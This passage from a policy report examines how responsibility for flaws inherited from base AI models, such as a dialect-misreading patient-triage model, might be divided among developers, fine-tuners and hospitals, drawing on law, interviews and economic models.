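| Weak resistance to misuse | Usually not for the model, though an application that it makes insecure may qualify | Possibly, if it makes the product insecure |
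| Backdoor | Possibly | Probably, if an attacker can trigger it |

Even for a backdoor, the duty requires the manufacturer to inform only the maintainer, not to find and warn every other company that uses the same component. An old model may have no maintainer, as with Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Runway stopped supporting it.

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products that the EU's medical device regulation covers, so if the patient-message product is a medical device, the software firm wouldn't have this duty even for a backdoor.

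## How should responsibility be divided?

Some people would assign responsibility for inherited flaws mainly to the base-model developer, because it trained the model. Others would assign it mainly to whoever decides how to use the model, because the use determines whether a flaw hurts anyone. Still others would divide it according to what each organisation knows and controls. The best division may differ for finding a flaw, repairing it and paying for the harm.

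### Whose job do engineers think it is?

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. Most accepted that AI systems could do harm but thought dealing with it was someone else's job, almost always someone outside their own team.

Engineers far upstream tended to think their work was too general to scrutinise. One researcher, who had developed a method for making models more accurate, could think of no misuse that didn't apply to any machine learning. Upstream work was also compared to making pipe-making equipment for a customer who turns the pipes into gun barrels.

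An engineer in the middle of the chain had built and published translation demos using open-source components. He didn't take full responsibility for the components, and he expected the next engineer to know about bias. In his view, "the final responsibility lies at the client's side".

Engineers further downstream could see the possible harm more clearly but felt less able to address its source. The technical lead at a virtual reality company distrusted Facebook and compared his product's dependence on its headsets and platform to building on sand. *Thinking Upstream* (Widder and Wong, 2023) reports that upstream developers considered their work too "general purpose" for ethical scrutiny, while downstream developers felt unequipped to fix the problems they had inherited.

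Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that an engineer can work on one without understanding the rest. Modularity suits ordinary code better than fine-tuned models, whose ingredients mix.

The interviews took place before ChatGPT came out, and the researchers found some participants through their own contacts, so the study can't show how common these attitudes are today. It does suggest that better documents alone won't solve the problem. One student building software to detect cancer didn't know how an X-ray machine produced his images, so he would have struggled to understand a warning about them.

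### The case for the base-model developer

The developer has the original data and usually has more researchers and computing power than its customers. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) cites a Berkeley risk-management guide that argues that only upstream developers can meaningfully apply many of the necessary controls.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, also consider upstream developers a sensible place to start. They focus mainly on risks that fine-tuners add, for example by removing a model's safeguards, but the options they compare would also affect inherited flaws. The last column applies these options to the patient-message case.

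| Approach | Main advantage | Main problem | Likely effect on the dialect flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate fine-tuners directly | A regulator can act against a dangerous change | Fine-tuners are numerous and may know little about the base model | The software firm has to test its product, but may not know where to look |
| Regulate fine-tuning through upstream developers | There are fewer companies to supervise | Developers can't predict every change and may forbid useful ones | The firm learns what the developer knows about the model's limits |
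| Rely on injury law and voluntary guidance | It avoids a large new regulatory system | Victims may lack proof, and companies can ignore guidance | Some patients receive compensation after the harm |

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone and binding rules for upstream developers. They would regulate a fine-tuner only if the base model was already regulated and the fine-tuner had knowingly weakened its safeguards significantly or had another reason to think the changes created an unacceptable risk. The fine-tuner would then have to register and show that the risk was acceptable. The software firm has done nothing like this, so the scheme would probably not regulate it, even though its product endangers patients.

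Their comparisons with other industries have the same limitation. The maker of a generic drug must show that the drug is equivalent to the original, with the same active ingredient, form and strength. Williams and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuner could similarly have to show that its model meets the base model's safety benchmarks. But a fine-tuned model can match its base model perfectly and still misread the dialect, because the base model misreads it too.

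The second comparison is with aircraft. A company that designs new wingtips to save fuel needs a supplemental certificate, which requires testing how the change affects the whole aircraft. Minor changes need less scrutiny, and a fundamental redesign may need an entirely new certificate. This approach is closer to what the patient-message product needs, since someone would test the finished system. However, the base model, unlike the original aircraft, has no certification.

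Their example from the food industry fits inherited flaws better. EU food businesses must be able to identify the supplier of each product and the businesses they sold it to. If an ingredient turns out to be contaminated, the authorities can trace it back to its source and then forward to every other product that contains it. Like a bill of materials, similar records for models would help only after someone had found a flaw.

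The strongest objection to making the developer mainly responsible is that it can't foresee every use of its model. If the law held it responsible for all of them, the developer might forbid medical use or stop allowing fine-tuning, and patients would lose good products as well as bad ones.

### The case for whoever chooses the use

The UK has mostly taken this approach. According to Teichmann, the government relies on existing regulators and laws, so an employer that uses AI must obey equality law and a bank must obey financial rules. The government has not imposed statutory duties on base-model developers.

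One advantage of holding the deployer responsible is that somebody is clearly answerable. A patient knows which hospital treated her but has probably never heard of the base model. How the deployer chose to use the model also matters a great deal morally, because that choice made the dialect flaw dangerous.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by Reed and colleagues, gives the main objection, which is that the organisation using the system becomes liable for "risks they cannot understand or control". In theory the organisation could demand the missing information in a contract, but a hospital that has never thought about dialects won't ask for results broken down by dialect.

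This objection is strong against requiring the hospital to find or repair the flaw, but weaker against requiring the hospital or the software firm to pay, because paying requires no knowledge of the model.

### Dividing duties by control and knowledge

Reed and colleagues would keep the user of the system primarily responsible, but also hold suppliers accountable based on their knowledge, control, contribution to the risk and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft helped fund the research and would benefit from a rule that left its customers primarily responsible, because it sells AI services to other businesses. The researchers take responsibility for their own views.

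Teichmann proposes four similar criteria for allocating duties:

- Control: who can change how the model works or how people use it?
- Foreseeability: who could reasonably expect the harm?
- Benefit: who gains from the product?
- Capability: who has the expertise, money and access to do something about the flaw?

In the patient-message case, with a free open-weight model, they might apply as follows.

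| Criterion | Base-model developer | Software firm | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Chose the original training data, but can't change the firm's copy | Can retrain its copy and change the urgency thresholds | Can have nurses read every message |
| Foreseeability | Could expect weak results in rare dialects, but not this use | Could expect some patients to write in dialect | Knows its patients best |
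| Benefit | Earns nothing directly from this product | Earns money from each sale | Saves nurses' time |
| Capability | Has researchers, computing power and the original data | Can collect and label messages | Can see what later happened to patients |

Here the criteria favour giving most of the work to the software firm. It controls the copy of the model that ranks the messages, profits from the product, could have expected the problem and can probably repair it with relevant data.

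The answer is less clear if the firm rents a hosted model that it can't retrain. The developer then controls the model, can repair it, and earns money from it, but the firm and the hospital are still better able to foresee harm to these patients. For such cases, Teichmann suggests asking who controls the relevant aspect of the model and can deal with it. This test makes sense for repairs, because ordering a repair from someone who can't make it would be pointless. It doesn't settle who should have looked for the flaw or who should pay.

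Responsibility should also depend on the type of flaw. If a model reproduces personal data from its training text, Teichmann thinks the developer is far better able than a deployer to detect and reduce the problem. Teichmann also argues that a small company may be unable to retrain a base model extensively, so it might only have to document the model's limits and test its own narrow use. That seems right for memorised data but too lenient for the dialect flaw, which the firm might fix with a modest number of well-chosen messages.

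Control is also an awkward criterion for open-weight models. Teichmann uses it to explain why the law relaxes some duties once a developer has published the weights and can no longer control them. But the developer had full control until then and chose to give it up. Applied mechanically, the criterion would let a developer escape responsibility by releasing a model before testing it.

If developers only have to disclose flaws they know about, they have a reason not to look for more. One solution is to hold them responsible for flaws a reasonable developer would have found, but then somebody has to decide which tests a reasonable developer would run.

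The strongest objection to sharing responsibility is that everyone can blame someone else. *No One to Blame* (2026) identifies supply chains as one source of accountability gaps, and argues that when several people within an organisation share responsibility, it can become so diluted that nobody is answerable. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* warns of a "nobody's fault" environment across the whole chain. Teichmann thinks the four criteria would prevent this, which seems optimistic. In the patient-message case, the developer could argue that the firm had control, the firm could argue that the developer had the expertise, and the hospital could argue that it had neither.

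Companies can divide the work and be clear about who is responsible for what. A rule could name one organisation for each duty before anything goes wrong, and still let an injured patient claim full compensation from any company at fault.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Economists who study law often argue that a duty should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. This rule, usually associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, does not depend on who caused the problem. If a developer can prevent an injury for $100 and a hospital would have to spend $1,000, the developer should do it, because that leaves $900 for other uses.

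Suppose that 200 products inherit the same flaw. The developer could repair the base model for $1 million, or each fine-tuner could repair its own product for $50,000, which would cost $10 million altogether. A rule that assigns responsibility to whoever can repair the flaw at the lowest total cost would make the developer responsible, as it would for any number of products above 20.

However, the upstream repair doesn't automatically fix the products. If each fine-tuner has to spend $10,000 to repeat its fine-tuning and tests, the total rises to $3 million. This is still much cheaper than 200 separate repairs, but the upstream repair is now worthwhile only if more than 25 products are affected. If only 15 of the 200 products serve people who write in the dialect, their fine-tuners could fix them for $750,000, and the rule would favour leaving the base model alone.

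Now suppose that only deployers can detect the flaw, because it shows up only in records of what happened to patients. A law requiring the developer to find and fix it would achieve nothing, however cheap the repair. Suppose also that each hospital uses a different product and can check its records for $5,000. Checks at all 200 hospitals would cost $1 million, bringing the total to $4 million if the developer then repaired the flaw, or $11 million if the fine-tuners did.

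A single hospital's check might even be enough if its report reached the developer. But each hospital would save money by waiting for another to check, so perhaps none would check. This is a good argument for requiring some hospitals to check and report, or for paying them to do it.

Real companies rarely know these figures in advance. The rule also leaves out who is harmed. If the dialect has few speakers, the cheapest option may be to leave the flaw in place and compensate them, or pay them nothing if they don't sue. Many people would think this unfair even if the figures were correct.

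### Could the companies settle it by bargaining?

If bargaining were free and everyone knew about the flaw, the law might not need to assign the repair to whoever could do it most cheaply. The 200 fine-tuners could each pay the developer $5,000 to repair the base model and spend $10,000 on the update, which would save each of them $35,000 compared with making their own repair. In practice, a fine-tuner may refuse to contribute in the hope that the others will pay, and nobody will bargain over a flaw they haven't discovered.

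*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) presents a mathematical model of bargaining between a developer and a fine-tuner. The two companies first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then invests in the AI model's performance, and the fine-tuner decides whether to improve it further. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of performance, and each company's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes.

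If the developer receives a share δ of the revenue, it raises performance to δ/(2*c*₀), where *c*₀ measures how costly improvement is for the developer. The fine-tuner then adds (1 − δ)/(2*c*₁), where *c*₁ is the same measure for the fine-tuner. If they split the revenue equally and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are both 1, the developer raises performance to 0.25 and the fine-tuner raises it to 0.5. Each receives revenue of 0.25, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

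A larger share of the revenue gives a company more reason to invest, so even a developer that could dictate the terms may leave some of it to the fine-tuner. If the fine-tuner's cost is half the developer's, for instance, the developer earns most by taking two-thirds of the revenue. With several fine-tuners, some improve the model, some sell it unchanged and others stay out of the market. Those that sell it unchanged, which Laufer and colleagues call free-riders, would pass on every flaw in the base model.

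The model makes several strong assumptions:

- Both companies know each other's costs.
- Better performance always brings in more revenue.
- They agree on the split before either invests, and normally both get nothing if they can't agree.

These assumptions suit a negotiated partnership better than a free download. The formula predicts that a developer whose share is zero won't invest at all, so developers that release free models must have other motives. The economic model also covers only performance, not safety. A flaw that customers don't notice may not reduce revenue, and then neither company would earn anything by repairing it.

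Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add safety and a regulator that sets minimum standards. They find that a weak standard for fine-tuners alone can make the final product less safe. If the same numbers as before now measure safety, the product reaches 0.5 without regulation. If the law requires the fine-tuner to reach 0.45, the developer can invest nothing and leave the fine-tuner to meet the standard alone. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.225, while the product's safety falls to 0.45.

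Legal standards for both companies can avoid this. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the fine-tuner must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Both do better than before because each can rely on the other to invest. Without them, either company could promise to invest more and then break the promise.

This is a good theoretical argument against regulating only the finished product, at least if the standard is low. But the model treats safety as one number that a regulator can measure and strictly enforce. A standard based on average accuracy would not catch the dialect flaw, whichever company had to meet it.

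### Would upstream duties deter free releases?

A developer that gives its model away earns nothing directly from it, so even a modest legal duty may lead it to keep the weights private or not release the model. Fine-tuners would then have fewer models to choose from. They could also lose the ability to inspect the weights and repair flaws themselves, the way Perplexity did with DeepSeek-R1.

Some duties would also be impossible to perform. A host can monitor its customers and cut off those who misuse a model, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many such measures are impractical for open models.

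These are good reasons to choose the duties carefully, but not to abandon them. Publishing test results, a list of untested groups and an address for reporting problems takes little work if the developer has already done the tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) also suggests that policymakers consider how a system is released when they allocate responsibility for it.

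Releasing a model openly can strengthen the case for testing it first, because the developer can't correct other people's copies later. But thorough testing is expensive, and a university may not be able to afford it.

Duties could therefore depend on the developer's size and motives. Teichmann notes that the AI Act already makes some allowance for smaller providers. A large company that releases free weights to attract customers to its cloud service can reasonably pay for broad tests, including tests of dialects. A university could publish what it knows and state what it hasn't tested. Some developers might still decide not to release their models, and nobody seems to have measured how many would.
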